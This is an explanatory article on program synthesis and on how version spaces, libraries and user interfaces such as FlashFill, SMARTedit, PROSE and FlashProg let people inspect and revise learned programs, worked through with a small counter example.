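# Editable hypothesis representations in program synthesis and library learning

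## What it means for a learned program to be editable

Program synthesis is the task of automatically finding a computer program from a description of what it should do. The description may be a logical formula, a sentence in English, an unfinished program or a handful of examples. Unlike a compiler, which translates a complete description into code by fixed rules, a synthesiser usually has to search through many possible programs for one that fits an incomplete description. *Program Synthesis* (Gulwani, Polozov and Singh, 2017), a survey of the field, characterises a synthesiser by the kind of description it accepts, the space of programs it searches and the search technique it uses.

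A learner can also use program synthesis to explain what it observes. Its observations replace the user's description, and any program that reproduces them is a possible explanation. Many systems keep one program and discard the rest. Others store their results in a form that people and machines can revise: a version space holds every program that still fits the observations, an e-graph groups expressions known to be equal, a library holds reusable functions, and a program world model holds rules for how the surroundings change. Revision matters because a program that fits all its examples can still be wrong.

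### Programs from examples

In programming by example, the user supplies some inputs and the output the program should produce for each. The best-known product that works this way is FlashFill, which Microsoft released in Excel 2013. The user fills in a cell or two of a new column by hand, and FlashFill synthesises a program that completes the remaining rows.

Examples are easy to give, but many different programs can fit the same ones. Solar-Lezama (2018) notes in *Introduction to Inductive Synthesis* that an enormous number of functions satisfy factorial(6) = 720. According to Gulwani and colleagues, FlashFill's language may contain millions of programs that fit the single example "John Smith" → "Smith, J.", most of which don't capture what the user meant. In *Programming Not Only by Example*, Peleg, Shoham and Yahav (2017) counted the programs that fit the initial examples for 14 small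 Scala exercises. Even when they allowed no program longer than the right answer, they found between 2 and 1,663 candidates per exercise, with the most for finding the median of a list.

One remedy is to restrict the language. A domain-specific language (DSL) is a small programming language for one kind of task, with only the operations its designers expect to need. Solar-Lezama describes a DSL for lists with ten constructs, including sorting, joining and recursion. Given one example, the numbers 1 to 8 in reverse order, the shortest matching program in that DSL correctly reverses any list. In Python, infinitely many programs would match. But a DSL can express fewer functions than a general-purpose language. *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?* (2024) describes a DSL as hard-coding what a human engineer finds promising.

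More recently, as *Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction* (2025) recounts, researchers have turned from hand-made DSLs to large language models that write Python. The model proposes candidate programs, and the system runs them on the examples and discards those that fail. This widens the space of possible programs, but the ambiguity remains. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) starts from the fact that infinitely many programs fit any finite set of examples but diverge on other inputs. The bias that selects among them used to be in a grammar that a person could read, and is now in a probability distribution over text, which is much harder to read.

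In any language, the synthesiser has to search for programs that match the examples and then choose among them. Solar-Lezama illustrates two styles of search with the equation 4n = 28. An enumerative search tries one number after another until it reaches 7, while a symbolic search rearranges the equation and divides. Choosing among the matches is the ranking problem, and according to *DeepCoder* (2016), a popular answer is to return the shortest program. Ranking helps, but it cannot recover an intention that the examples leave open. In *Interactive Program Synthesis* (2017), Le, Raza and colleagues, who worked on FlashFill and related tools, do not regard ranking as a complete solution.

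### A counter and a switch

A very small case shows the whole difficulty. A counter shows 2. Someone presses a switch beside it, and the counter shows 4. The learner may explain this only with programs of the form `A+B` or `A*B`, where `A` and `B` are each either `x`, the number on the counter before the press, or the constant `2`. Two operators and two choices for each gap make eight programs, and all eight turn 2 into 4. When the counter shows 5, they disagree:

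| Programs | What they compute | Prediction after a press at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| `2+2`, `2*2` | always 4 | 4 |
| `x+2`, `2+x` | add two | 7 |
| `x+x`, `x*2`, `2*x` | double | 10 |
| `x*x` | square | 25 |

Each of these programs is a hypothesis, meaning a possible explanation of the learner's evidence. The hypothesis space is the set of all programs that the DSL allows. Here it consists of the same eight programs, because the one observation has ruled out none of them.

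Each hypothesis is also a tiny world model, the part of a learner that predicts what happens next, given the present state and an action. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) finds no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict, and traces the idea to Kenneth Craik's 1943 proposal that organisms carry "working models" of the physical world in their minds. The narrow sense used here is close to the one that *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adopts for models that work on text, which is a function from a state and an action to the next state. For the counter, `x*2` takes the state 5 and the action "press" and returns 10. *VisualPatchWorld* (2026) lists the advantages of a world model in the form of a program, which people can inspect, edit, run with little compute and check against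 data.

The table also shows two reasons why several programs fit. `x+2` and `x*2` are different hypotheses about the counter, and we can distinguish them by pressing again. `x+x` and `x*2` are the same hypothesis written in two ways, so they give the same result however many times we press.

Chan and Cotterell give a formula for weighing such hypotheses. The weight of a program *f* after the examples *D* is

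p(*f* | *D*) ∝ p₀(*f*) × (1 if *f* reproduces every example in *D*, otherwise 0),

where p₀ is the prior, the weight that the program had before any evidence. If all eight programs start equal, doubling gets 3/8 of the weight, adding two and "always 4" get 2/8 each, and squaring gets 1/8. Doubling leads only because the DSL has three ways to write it, so the choice of vocabulary already contains a preference.

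Their method also chooses the next input to ask about by how much information the answer is expected to provide. Another press at 2 would provide none, because every program predicts 4. A press at 0 would provide 1.5 bits but would not distinguish doubling from squaring, since both give 0. A press at 5 would separate all four behaviours and provide about 1.9 bits.

### Running a hypothesis and revising it

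To execute a hypothesis is to run it and read off a prediction. Starting from 5, two simulated presses give 10 and then 20 under `x*2`, or 7 and then 9 under `x+2`. The simulated counter changes, but the program does not. Overwriting a wrong prediction by hand leaves the program alone too: someone who types 10 over the 7 that `x+2` produced will see 7 again the next time. Revision changes what the learner will run from then on. An edit, in this sense, is a deliberate change to a stored hypothesis, its evidence, its preferences or its vocabulary. Six kinds of edit are useful for comparing representations:

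- Add evidence. The counter shows 5, someone presses the switch, and it shows 10. Only `x+x`, `x*2` and `2*x` remain.
- Retract evidence. The reading of 10 turns out to be a mistake, and the other five programs should come back. A learner that stored only `x*2` has nothing to bring back. Nor has one that stored only the current weights, because the formula has multiplied the failed programs by zero. It needs the prior and a record of the evidence.
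- Replace one part. Putting `x` in place of `2` turns `x*2` into `x*x`. The program still explains the step from 2 to 4, but its prediction at 5 moves from 10 to 25.
- Require or forbid a part. Peleg and colleagues let users exclude a sequence of operations, demand one, or fix how the program begins. Le and colleagues describe a constraint that marks part of the input as relevant, which eliminates programs that do not use it. If the first reading is the only evidence, requiring `x` removes `2+2` and `2*2`, while forbidding `*` leaves the four sums.
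- Change a preference. If `x*x` starts with half of the total weight and the other seven programs share the rest equally, the best guess at 5 becomes 25. No program drops out, and a later reading of 10 could still overturn the guess.
- Change the vocabulary. Adding powers, `A^B`, brings in four more programs. All four turn 2 into 4, so twelve programs now fit, and 32 and 3,125 join the predictions for 5.

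Edits to evidence have a precedent in the logic of belief revision, which represents a believer by a set of sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes the three operations of the field's dominant theory. Expansion adds a sentence, contraction removes one, and revision adds a sentence while removing whatever would contradict it. An extra observation enlarges the set of beliefs in belief revision, whereas in program synthesis it shrinks the set of programs that fit.

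The theory's most debated postulate, recovery, requires that removing a belief and then putting it back restore all the original beliefs. Its critics imagine a reader who learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then finds out that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any child. A reliable source later confirms that Cleopatra did have a child. The reader should accept this without returning to the belief that she had a son and a daughter. Which beliefs a retraction should remove depends on where each one came from, and a list of conclusions alone does not include their sources.

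### Four tests of editability

The field has no agreed measure of how editable a representation is. This comparison uses the four tests below as working criteria, and a representation can pass some and fail others.

A person or another program should be able to find out which alternative hypotheses fit and where they differ. A learner that stores only `x*2` doesn't allow this, because it has no record of `x+2`. Storing every candidate is not enough either. Le and colleagues report that a set of candidates typically contains thousands of programs and that people struggle to reason about the differences, so they added a component that turns the differences into questions for the user.

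Changes to an editable program should be local, so that one intended change needs one alteration in one identifiable place. This depends on how a hypothesis is written as well as on what it computes. Suppose the switch now triples the number and the DSL has gained the constant `3`. `x*2` can be repaired by replacing `2` with `3`. `x+x` has the same behaviour as `x*2`, but it would need a third term, and the form `A+B` allows only two. A short alteration can still have wide effects. *World Editing* (Ku, Law and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents that modify the games Minecraft and Terraria, points out that a change to a whole system of the game may take little code and still require several interacting components to stay consistent.

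An edit should preserve unrelated behaviour. If the learner also has a rule that the counter keeps its number while nobody touches the switch, correcting the effect of a press should not change that rule. Ku and colleagues include this condition in their definition of an edit, and for 30 of their 110 tasks they compared the modified game with the original to look for unwanted changes. Running without errors is weak evidence that an edit worked, because most of the failed edits in their study still built and loaded but then behaved wrongly. The system *CodingDINO* (2026) provides examples of successful edits. A language model writes a program that redraws the scene in a video, and changing one line raises the camera over a motorway while the vehicles keep their paths. In another scene, a line that triples the width of a carton leaves the robot carrying it along the same path, with the carton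 now sticking out on both sides of its torso. The program preserved the path, but a real robot might not be able to follow it with such a load, so someone has to decide which behaviour counts as unrelated.

A user's edit to the program should survive later learning unless new evidence refutes it. Suppose a user replaces the learner's `x+2` with `x*2`, and the learner then observes the counter stay at 0 after a press. If it searches again using only the two observations, it may return `x*x`, which fits both, and discard the user's correction. To keep the correction, the learner has to record it as a constraint or preference alongside the evidence. But a press that takes the counter from 3 to 9 refutes `x*2`, and keeping the edit after that would be worse than losing it.

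### Inspecting and steering

Inspecting a hypothesis means working out from its stored form what it will predict and how. Steering a learner means deliberately changing which hypotheses it will use. A representation can support either one without supporting the other.

Peleg and colleagues describe a programmer who wants the most frequent pair of adjacent letters in a string. The synthesiser shows a candidate that returns the alphabetically smallest pair, using the operation `min`. The programmer sees at once that `min` does not belong there. If the synthesiser accepts only examples, she can't reject `min` directly and has to invent a string whose most frequent pair comes late in the alphabet. This rules out the candidate but leaves others that contain `min`. Peleg and colleagues prove that no set of examples can exclude an operation if any program equivalent to the right one contains it,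 because examples only separate programs that compute different functions. In the counter's DSL, no series of presses can exclude `*` in favour of `x+x`, since `x*2` always gives the same result, but a user who can forbid operations can exclude `*` in one step.

FlashFill users, by contrast, steer it by correcting a cell, and Excel need not show them the program. A related tool, FlashExtract, did show its program, and Le and colleagues quote a Microsoft-certified expert who wrote, "If you can understand this, you're a better person than I am." Readable code would have solved only part of the problem. Le and colleagues observed that even users who could program did not gain enough confidence from reading the result, partly because they were unsure what they wanted in cases they had not yet seen. Someone who reads `x*2` knows that the model will predict 10 when the counter shows 5, but she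 still has to press the switch to find out whether the counter really doubles.

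## Version spaces: storing every program that still fits the evidence

A learner that stored only `x*2` could not recover the other seven programs that explained the counter's first press. A version space contains every program in the hypothesis space that agrees with the examples so far, which here means all eight. A plain list is enough for eight programs, but the languages behind spreadsheet tools allow far more programs than a computer could list. Research on version spaces has therefore largely focused on storing such a set without listing every program.

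### Mitchell's two boundaries

Version spaces come from concept learning, where a hypothesis is a rule for deciding which cases belong to a concept. In *Version Spaces*, Mitchell (1977) presented candidate elimination, a procedure that finds every rule consistent with a set of positive and negative cases without backtracking. He discussed it in connection with Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules for chemical spectroscopy.

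One rule is more general than another if it accepts every case the other accepts and at least one more. The most general rules in the version space form its general boundary, G, and the most specific ones form its specific boundary, S. The textbook chapter *7.8 Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space* explains that these two boundaries determine the version space, because every other member lies between them.

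Suppose a lamp lights up for some unbroken range of whole numbers between 0 and 10. It lit at 4 and 6 and stayed dark at 1 and 9. The narrowest range that fits is 4 to 6, and the widest is 2 to 8. The lower end may be 2, 3 or 4 and the upper end 6, 7 or 8, so a learner can represent all nine possible ranges, or hypotheses, by storing only the narrowest and the widest. If the lamp then stays dark at 3, the learner shrinks the widest range to 4 to 8, which eliminates six of the nine hypotheses.

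The counter's programs have no such order. `x+2` and `x*2` each return one number for each input, so neither accepts more cases than the other.

### From rules to programs

In *Version Space Algebra and its Application to Programming by Demonstration*, Lau, Domingos and Weld extended version spaces from yes-or-no rules to functions with any kind of output. Lau, Wolfman and colleagues (2001) developed the method in more detail in *Programming by demonstration using version space algebra*. They started from the idea that the boundaries of a version space need a partial order on the hypotheses, but that order doesn't have to be generality.

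Their text editor, for example, orders search strings by prefix. If a user moves the cursor to just before the word "Total", she may have been looking for "T", "To", "Tot" or any longer string that starts there. The learner stores only the shortest and longest candidates. When she moves to a second place, it shortens the longest candidate to the prefix shared by the text at both places. If the cursor passed the word "Tax" on the way, "T" cannot have been the target, so the shortest candidate becomes "To".

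Larger spaces are combinations of small ones, which is why Lau and colleagues call the method an algebra. Write VS(*H*, *D*) for the hypotheses in the space *H* that agree with the examples *D*. The algebra has these operators:

- Union: VS(*H*₁, *D*) ∪ VS(*H*₂, *D*) = VS(*H*₁ ∪ *H*₂, *D*), provided that both spaces have the same types of input and output. The learner keeps the two spaces side by side.
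- Join: the set of all pairs ⟨*h*₁, *h*₂⟩ in which *h*₁ comes from one version space, *h*₂ comes from another, and the pair agrees with the combined examples. The designer decides what a pair means. In the text editor it can mean "do *h*₁, then *h*₂".
- Independent join: a join in which *h*₁ and *h*₂ need only agree with their own examples, because the pair then always agrees with the combined ones.
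- Transform: a conversion of functions from one type to another. It turns the arithmetic function *f*(*n*) = *n* + *C* into the editing command "move down *C* rows", so that a designer can reuse the same simple space in many applications.

The earlier paper also defined the intersection of version spaces. The later paper omitted intersection because its authors had found no application for it, but later synthesisers depended on it.

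### Why an independent join is cheap

Suppose the cursor moves from row 5, column 1 to row 6, column 1. The row rule may be "go to row 6" or "go down one row", and the column rule may be "go to column 1" or "stay in the same column". Any row rule works with any column rule, so there are four complete hypotheses. The learner stores only the two row rules and the two column rules, and combines them when it needs a complete hypothesis.

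For an independent join of *V*₁ and *V*₂, the number of hypotheses multiplies while the storage adds:

hypotheses(*V*₁ ⋈ *V*₂) = hypotheses(*V*₁) × hypotheses(*V*₂)

storage(*V*₁ ⋈ *V*₂) = storage(*V*₁) + storage(*V*₂) + a constant

With ten independent choices of ten options each, the learner stores 100 options that stand for 10¹⁰ programs. The time to process a new example is also the sum of the times for each choice.

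In a dependent join, whether one part is right depends on the other. The learner may then have to write out the whole cross product, so in the worst case time and space grow with the product of the parts' sizes. Lau and colleagues describe a way around this, in which the designer declares a dependent join independent. For example, a join of two editing actions is dependent because a paste command makes no sense unless a cut or copy came first. Declaring it independent keeps the storage compact, but the version space will then contain some programs that paste from an empty clipboard.

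Joins also affect how much evidence a learner needs. A standard result in learning theory concerns a learner that returns some hypothesis consistent with *m* randomly drawn examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, that hypothesis is wrong on no more than a fraction ε of new cases if

*m* > (1/ε) × (ln |*H*| + ln(1/δ)),

where |*H*| is the number of hypotheses. Since a join multiplies |*H*|, it only adds to the logarithm. Joining two spaces therefore adds to the number of examples required and does not multiply it. Lau and colleagues note that this guarantee fails if the number of joined spaces has no limit.

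### Leaves, unions and joins

Later work tied the algebra to the grammar of a DSL. Polozov (2017), in *A Framework for Mass-Market Inductive Program Synthesis*, defines a version space algebra (VSA) as a structure *S* that takes one of three forms:

*S* := {*P*₁, …, *P*ₖ} | U(*S*₁, …, *S*ₖ) | *F*⋈(*S*₁, …, *S*ₖ)

A leaf, written with braces, lists programs explicitly. A union node U contains every program found in any of its children. A join node *F*⋈ has a DSL operator *F*, such as `+`, and represents every program that applies *F* to one program from each child. Nodes can share children, which saves more space. A join in this grammar always includes every combination of its children's programs, so representing a dependence between the parts requires additional nodes.

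Le and colleagues report that synthesisers typically work with large sets, of up to 10⁵⁰ programs, and that a VSA represents them in polynomial space. Polozov measured the structures built for 6,464 real tasks by a tool that extracts data from text. None had more than 8,000 nodes, though some represented about 10¹³ programs.

The counter's eight programs need four nodes. One leaf holds `x` and `2`. An addition join uses that leaf for both of its children, a multiplication join does the same, and a union combines the joins. Each join stands for 2 × 2 programs, which gives eight in total. The first observation, that 2 becomes 4, changes nothing, because `x` and `2` have the same value when the counter shows 2. Now suppose someone presses the switch at 3. The table shows what remains for different readings:

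| Evidence | Programs that fit | Stored form |
|---|---|---|
| 2 → 4 | all eight | `{x,2}+{x,2}`, `{x,2}*{x,2}` |
| 2 → 4, 3 → 6 | `x+x`, `x*2`, `2*x` | `{x}+{x}`, `{x}*{2}`, `{2}*{x}` |
| 2 → 4, 3 → 9 | `x*x` | `{x}*{x}` |
| 2 → 4, 3 → 6, 3 → 9 | none | empty |

If the counter shows 6, the addition join shrinks to a single program. The multiplication join has to split into one join for `x*2` and another for `2*x`, because `x` and `2` can each appear on either side, but only paired with the other. A single join with `{x,2}` on each side would also include `x*x` and `2*2`, which predict 9 and 4. The structure therefore grows from four nodes to six, even though the number of programs falls from eight to three.

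If the learner replaces the reading of 6 with 9, only `x*x` fits. If it keeps both readings, no program fits, because a program in this DSL cannot return two numbers for the same input. The user can infer from an empty version space that some reading is wrong or that the DSL is too small, but not which.

### Editing the set

To add evidence, a learner can build the version space for the new example alone and intersect it with the old one. Polozov gives rules for doing this on the nodes directly. Two joins with different operators have no programs in common. Two joins with the same operator intersect child by child:

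*F*⋈(*A*, *B*) ∩ *F*⋈(*C*, *D*) = *F*⋈(*A* ∩ *C*, *B* ∩ *D*)

For example, intersecting `{x}*{2}` with `{x}*{x}` leaves `x` on the left and nothing on the right, so the whole join is empty. The intersection's node count is at most proportional to the product of the two original node counts.

Le and colleagues instead convert the old version space into a smaller DSL. They can do this because a VSA has the same shape as a grammar, with unions as alternatives and joins as uses of an operator. After the reading of 6, the counter's new DSL would contain only `x+x`, `x*2` and `2*x`. The next search runs inside this DSL and checks only the latest example. If the underlying search finds every matching program, the result is the same as searching the full DSL again with all the examples.

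This made FlashFill 1.42 times as fast on average over 108 tasks. The gain was smaller for FlashExtract, a related tool for extracting data from text, and 12.7% of its 665 tasks slowed down by more than 10%. Le and colleagues found that the reduced sets contained fewer programs but could have a more complicated structure, sometimes with a union over several hundred joins. The counter's split multiplication join is a small example of this.

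A user replaces one part of a program by choosing another member of a child set. While the version space still contains `{x,2}*{x,2}`, the user can change `x*2` to `x*x` and the result will fit all the evidence, because every combination within a join does. After the reading of 6, each child has only one member, so no part can be replaced this way. The user can still move from `x*2` to `x+x`, but only by switching to a different join. An interface can therefore use the child sets to list alternatives that fit the evidence for each part of a program, as one of Polozov's prototypes did.

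Forbidding a part of a program is often simple. To forbid `*`, the learner deletes the multiplication join, and to forbid the constant `2`, it removes `2` from the leaf. Requiring a part can be harder. If every program must contain `x`, the learner has to exclude the combination of `2` with `2`. The remaining combinations no longer form a full product, so each join splits into two, one combining `{x}` with `{x,2}` and the other combining `{2}` with `{x}`.

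Changing a preference does not change the set of programs. The learner scores the programs with a new ranking function and picks the best. Polozov shows how to do this without listing every program, by ranking the programs in each child set first and combining only the best ones. This method requires that a higher-scoring part always produce a higher-scoring program. For example, a ranking that scores `x` above `2` must also score `x*x` above `x*2`, so the method can't be used with some reasonable preferences.

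When a DSL grows, the learner needs the old examples as well as new nodes in the version space. Adding powers to the counter's DSL takes one more join over the existing leaf, and the learner must then test the four new programs against the stored readings. None of them fits the readings 2 → 4 and 3 → 6, but if the second reading is 3 → 9, `x^2` fits and is added to the version space alongside `x*x`. A learner that had kept only the version space could not make this check.

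The structure also makes the programs easier to inspect, because a learner can group them by their output on a new input, which Polozov calls clustering. On the input 5, the leaf gives two values, 5 for `x` and 2 for `2`. Combining these values in each join yields four predictions, 4, 7, 10 and 25, and the programs behind each. A user who knows only that the answer is not 25 can then remove that whole group. In large DSLs, clustering is the most time-consuming operation in the search, and Polozov found no good theoretical bound on how long it takes.

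A version space does not record which program the user deliberately chose, so the system has to store that choice as a separate constraint. Le and colleagues do this for named parts of a program. A user extracting customer records can settle how to find the name, lock that part, and then work on the phone number. Later examples for the phone number will not change the locked part.

### Withdrawing evidence

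Retraction is harder because each update discards programs. If the reading of 6 is wrong, no operation on the three remaining programs can produce `x*x`. Le and colleagues' method assumes that each new set of constraints implies the previous one, so the set of programs can only shrink.

The most direct remedy is to keep all the examples and recompute the version space without the bad one. This guarantees exactly the set the learner would have had if it had never seen that example, but it requires another search. Saving a copy of the version space after each example makes it quick to undo the latest one, but withdrawing an early example still means recomputing everything after it. A learner can also store a separate version space for every example and intersect all but the rejected one. This needs more memory, and the intersections may be large.

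Stored examples also help find the mistake. With the readings 2 → 4, 3 → 6 and 3 → 9, the version space is empty. If the learner leaves out 3 → 6, it gets `x*x`, and if it leaves out 3 → 9, it gets the three doubling programs. Without 2 → 4, the space is still empty. So the two readings at 3 conflict, and someone has to press the switch again or decide which one to trust.

Another remedy is to keep a program that fails an example but lower its probability. Lau and colleagues propose this for noisy data, where examples may contain errors. For example, a learner that expects nine in ten readings to be right multiplies a program's weight by 0.9 when the program predicts a reading and by 0.1 when it does not. If all eight programs start equal, the three conflicting readings leave 67.5% of the weight on doubling, 22.5% on squaring and 10% on everything else. To withdraw 3 → 6, the learner divides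 each weight by the factor it applied for that reading, and squaring rises to 56%. The correction is exact because no program was removed.

These probabilities are only as good as the assumed error rate and the starting weights, which favour doubling here. They also make the storage less compact. After the reading of 6, `x*2` and `2*x` have high weights while `x*x` and `2*2` have low ones, and no separate weights for the left and right parts can multiply to give that pattern. Lau and colleagues left the problem of maintaining such a version space efficiently to future work. Their implementation gives failed programs a probability of zero.

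A synthesiser for noisy data can instead look for the program with the best score, which might count the examples a program contradicts and add a penalty for length. It returns an answer even when no program fits every example. On the three conflicting readings, doubling and squaring each miss one, while adding two and "always 4" each miss two. A further reading of 10 at 5 would break the tie in favour of doubling. An exhaustive search is guaranteed to find the program with the best score, but that program may not be the intended one if the score describes the errors poorly. For example, a switch that misreads every second press in the same way could give a wrong program the best score.

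### SMARTedit

Lau and colleagues built the text editor SMARTedit to test their algebra. The user performs a repetitive task once or twice, and SMARTedit learns a program to do the rest. Each program is a join of actions, such as moving the cursor or deleting text. Each action is a union of different kinds of command, which contain the spaces for rows, columns and search strings.

In one example, the user deletes a comment from a web page and asks SMARTedit to find the next one. The first comment happened to follow the word "sample", and the system's best guess, with 36% probability, is to move to just after the letters "ample". Its designers had made five-character search strings the most likely, and the marker that opens a comment has only four characters. The user rejects the guess and accepts the next one, which is correct. SMARTedit then removes every hypothesis that conflicts with her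 choice, and its confidence in the correct position for the third comment is 93%.

Lau and colleagues tested the system on 30 editing tasks, with an experienced user giving the demonstrations. The system learned 18 of them from one or two repetitions. The slowest task, converting an array of numbers to another format, took 19 repetitions. Two hypotheses agreed on the first 18 items and differed only on the nineteenth, which contained a line break. If the user had demonstrated that item earlier, three repetitions would have been enough. Like those first 18 items, the first press of the counter at 2 did not distinguish between competing hypotheses.

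SMARTedit could also work without marks for where each repetition began and ended, by keeping a union of programs of every possible length. The number of action spaces then grew with the square of the number of demonstrated actions. If the start of the task was also unmarked, it grew with the cube, and the version space never stopped growing because any new action might begin a new program.

Participants in a small user study said the system's main failing was that it could not undo more than one step. If a user wrongly confirmed a guess, the version space could become empty, and she then had to retrain the program from scratch.

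### FlashFill and PROSE

FlashFill brought version spaces to a mass-market product. Its programs build an output string by joining pieces, each either a constant or a part of the input. Polozov gives the example of extracting "425" from a phone number. The program may produce it whole, as "4" and "25", as "42" and "5", or one digit at a time. A 20-character string can be divided in 524,288 ways but has only 210 different pieces. FlashFill stores the programs for each piece once, in a graph whose paths are the possible divisions. If each piece had ten programs, 2,100 stored programs would represent about 6 × 10²⁰ complete ones.

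The original FlashFill had a search algorithm written for its own DSL, and even small changes to the language could require difficult changes to the algorithm. Polozov and his colleagues separated the search from the language in a method called FlashMeta, which Microsoft developed into the PROSE framework. The general search algorithm works backwards from the desired output. For each operator, the language's designer supplies a witness function, which computes what the operator's arguments would have to return for it to produce that output.

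For the counter, the search starts with the reading of 6 when `x` is 3 and looks for multiplications that produce it. The left part can be `x`, which requires the right part to return 2, or `2`, which requires it to return 3. The search follows each case separately and puts the results into a union, which splits the multiplication join.

Polozov examined 15 earlier synthesisers and found that 12 were instances of this method. Rebuilding FlashFill in PROSE cut its code from about 12,000 lines to 3,000 and took one month, compared with nine for the original. Extending the new version to express positions such as "ten characters after the first digit" took a few minutes, compared with an estimated couple of weeks for the old code. By 2017 more than ten Microsoft applications and outside projects used tools built on PROSE.

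The method works only for operators that can be run backwards with a reasonable amount of computation. A witness function for multiplication has to factor the output, which is impractical for very large numbers. A bitwise "or" of two 32-bit numbers can produce 32 ones in 3³² ways, or about two quadrillion, which is too many for the search to follow.

### When a language model proposes the programs

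The 2025 and 2026 systems described earlier, in which a language model writes candidate programs in Python, still use the basic idea of a version space by keeping the candidates that fit the examples. In Chan and Cotterell's formula, the factor that is either 1 or 0 determines which programs belong to the set.

The hypothesis space here is the list of programs that the model wrote. It is a single leaf with no joins, so 200 stored programs represent only 200 hypotheses. Python makes the compact form hard to recover because a program may combine almost any operations, including many that no witness function can invert. The system also can no longer guarantee that its set is complete. An empty version space for the counter's DSL means that no program in that DSL fits, whereas if all 200 Python programs fail, the model may not have proposed the right one yet.

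A flat list makes some edits easier. If the system keeps the examples and the programs that failed, it can rerun every program when a user withdraws a reading. This takes little computation with a few hundred candidates, and it restores every discarded program that fits the remaining evidence. Replacing part of a program is less safe than in a join. Combining the first half of one program that fits with the second half of another may produce a program that doesn't, so the system has to run the new program on all the examples before accepting it.

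## How people find and correct a wrong program

A learner may run the wrong program even when its version space contains the one the user wants. To correct the learner, the user has to notice the mistake and then give the learner enough information to choose again. Researchers have tested interfaces for reading the program and changing part of it, and for looking at its results and saying what they should have been.

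### Browsing programs or answering questions

John Walkenbach, who writes Excel textbooks, warned that most of the data FlashFill extracts will be correct, but that users may overlook the errors unless they check very carefully. *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example* (Mayer, Soares and colleagues, 2015) presented FlashProg, an interface for FlashFill, FlashExtract and similar tools.

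FlashProg's program view describes the current program in English. Clicking part of the description opens a menu of up to five alternatives from the version space, showing how many pieces of text each would add to or remove from the result. FlashProg can also find a place in the document where the candidate programs produce different results and ask the user which text to extract. The answer becomes a new example, and the synthesiser runs again.

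Twenty-nine people completed the study. They extracted data from a list of bank addresses, a page of Amazon search results and a log from a bioinformatics experiment. For one file they could only highlight examples, for a second they also had the program view, and for a third they had the questions instead of the program view. Mayer and colleagues checked 31 values they had picked in advance as needing attention, and did not tell participants about their errors.

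Participants made fewer errors with the questions than with highlighting alone (p = 0.01, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the interface had no effect). They also made fewer with the program view, but that difference narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.06). Error counts did not differ significantly between the two aids, and neither aid significantly changed how long people took. Participants preferred the questions. When the questions were available, 93% of participants used them, whereas only 45% opened the program view, and most of those did not report trying the alternatives. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the questions 5.4 for usefulness and the program view 4.2.

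It is unclear why the program view reduced errors when so few people opened it. Mayer and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked at the screen for longer and caught more mistakes, though the recorded times do not confirm this. One participant with over ten years of programming experience found the program "quite understandable" but could not tell how to modify it. More than 50 other people quit before finishing the study. The error counts include the tasks they completed, but the ratings come only from people who finished the study.

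### How to find a clarifying question

A clarifying question must use a distinguishing input, meaning one on which the surviving programs disagree. After the counter's first press, 5 is such an input and 2 is not. Whatever the user answers about 5, the remaining programs all compute the same thing, and she doesn't have to read any code or invent an example.

In 2010, Jha and colleagues built a synthesiser that generated two programs that fitted the evidence and an input on which their outputs differed. FlashProg looks for such an input in the user's own file. It makes ten variants of the top-ranked program by swapping in alternatives from the version space, runs them on the file, and asks the user about the first place where a variant's output differs from the current program's. In the study, no field took more than five rounds of questions. Le and colleagues later extended the idea beyond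 outputs, so that a system can ask a yes-or-no or multiple-choice question about any property it accepts as a constraint.

Using the user's own file keeps the questions relevant, but programs that agree on this file may still differ on another file. Participants seem to have sensed this, since they were somewhat more confident in their results after answering questions (p = 0.07) but did not report significantly more trust in running the program on other data.

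### Accepting and rejecting parts of a program

Users can't remove an operation that makes no difference to the output by answering questions about outputs. Peleg and colleagues let users exclude or require parts of a program, and tested this kind of feedback with 32 developers, only eight of whom already knew Scala. One group could give examples, another could give feedback on parts, and a third could do both. The tasks were to build a histogram, count the lines that contain text and find the most frequent word. The synthesiser displayed the value that each step of a candidate program produced.

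| Feedback allowed | Median time per round, by task | Median number of rounds, by task | Sessions that ended in a correct program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 71–168 seconds | 2–4 | 28 of 32 |
| Parts only | 50–61 seconds | 8–15 | 18 of 27 |
| Both | 54–96 seconds | 7.5–8 | 24 of 32 |

Judging part of a program was quicker than inventing an example, but developers needed more rounds, so the total time did not change significantly. Developers who could only judge parts also accepted more wrong programs. Peleg and colleagues attribute this to the fact that, without new examples, these developers saw intermediate values for only one input, and a wrong program can look right on one input. However, each group had only about ten people, so the differences in correctness could be due to chance.

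Feedback on parts of a program did help people remove useless code. In 10 of the 11 histogram sessions with examples only, the developer accepted a program that worked but was not the intended one, often because it contained a superfluous step such as converting a map into a map. One developer complained that "it insists on using take(5) no matter what I do". When developers could give both kinds of feedback, examples made up only about a third of it. The study may overstate how often people need to reject parts, because the synthesiser was designed not to favour short programs and so showed some needlessly complicated ones.

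### Showing the search

All of these interfaces need at least one program that fits the evidence. If the search runs out of time before finding one, the user has nothing to correct. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Program Synthesis*, addressed this problem by showing users what the synthesiser had already tried. Their system produces regular expressions, which are patterns that describe sets of strings, and can try more than 20,000 in 20 seconds. Users could view the candidates as a line chart of how many examples each one satisfied, as a sample of individual patterns, or as a search tree. A node such as `or(?,?)` in the tree stood for every pattern that offers a choice between two alternatives. The user could tell the synthesiser to explore that branch first or abandon it.

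Eighteen students each tried one task with this interface and another with an existing interactive synthesiser, with 20 minutes for each. Eleven succeeded with the new interface and five with the old one, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.09). On the two hardest tasks, 5 of 12 attempts succeeded with the new interface and none of 12 with the old (p = 0.04). This is weaker evidence because Zhang and colleagues made the second comparison after finding no significant difference in the first. *Assuage* (Hu, Vaithilingam and colleagues, 2021) found a significantly higher success rate when 21 participants could guide a search for assembly code, the low-level instructions that a processor runs.

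Thirteen of the 18 students liked the search tree best, five preferred the samples and nobody chose the chart. The chart showed that the search was progressing but gave students no information they could act on. Eight students started with a wrong idea of the solution, and some of them realised this when they saw every pattern in their chosen branch fail.

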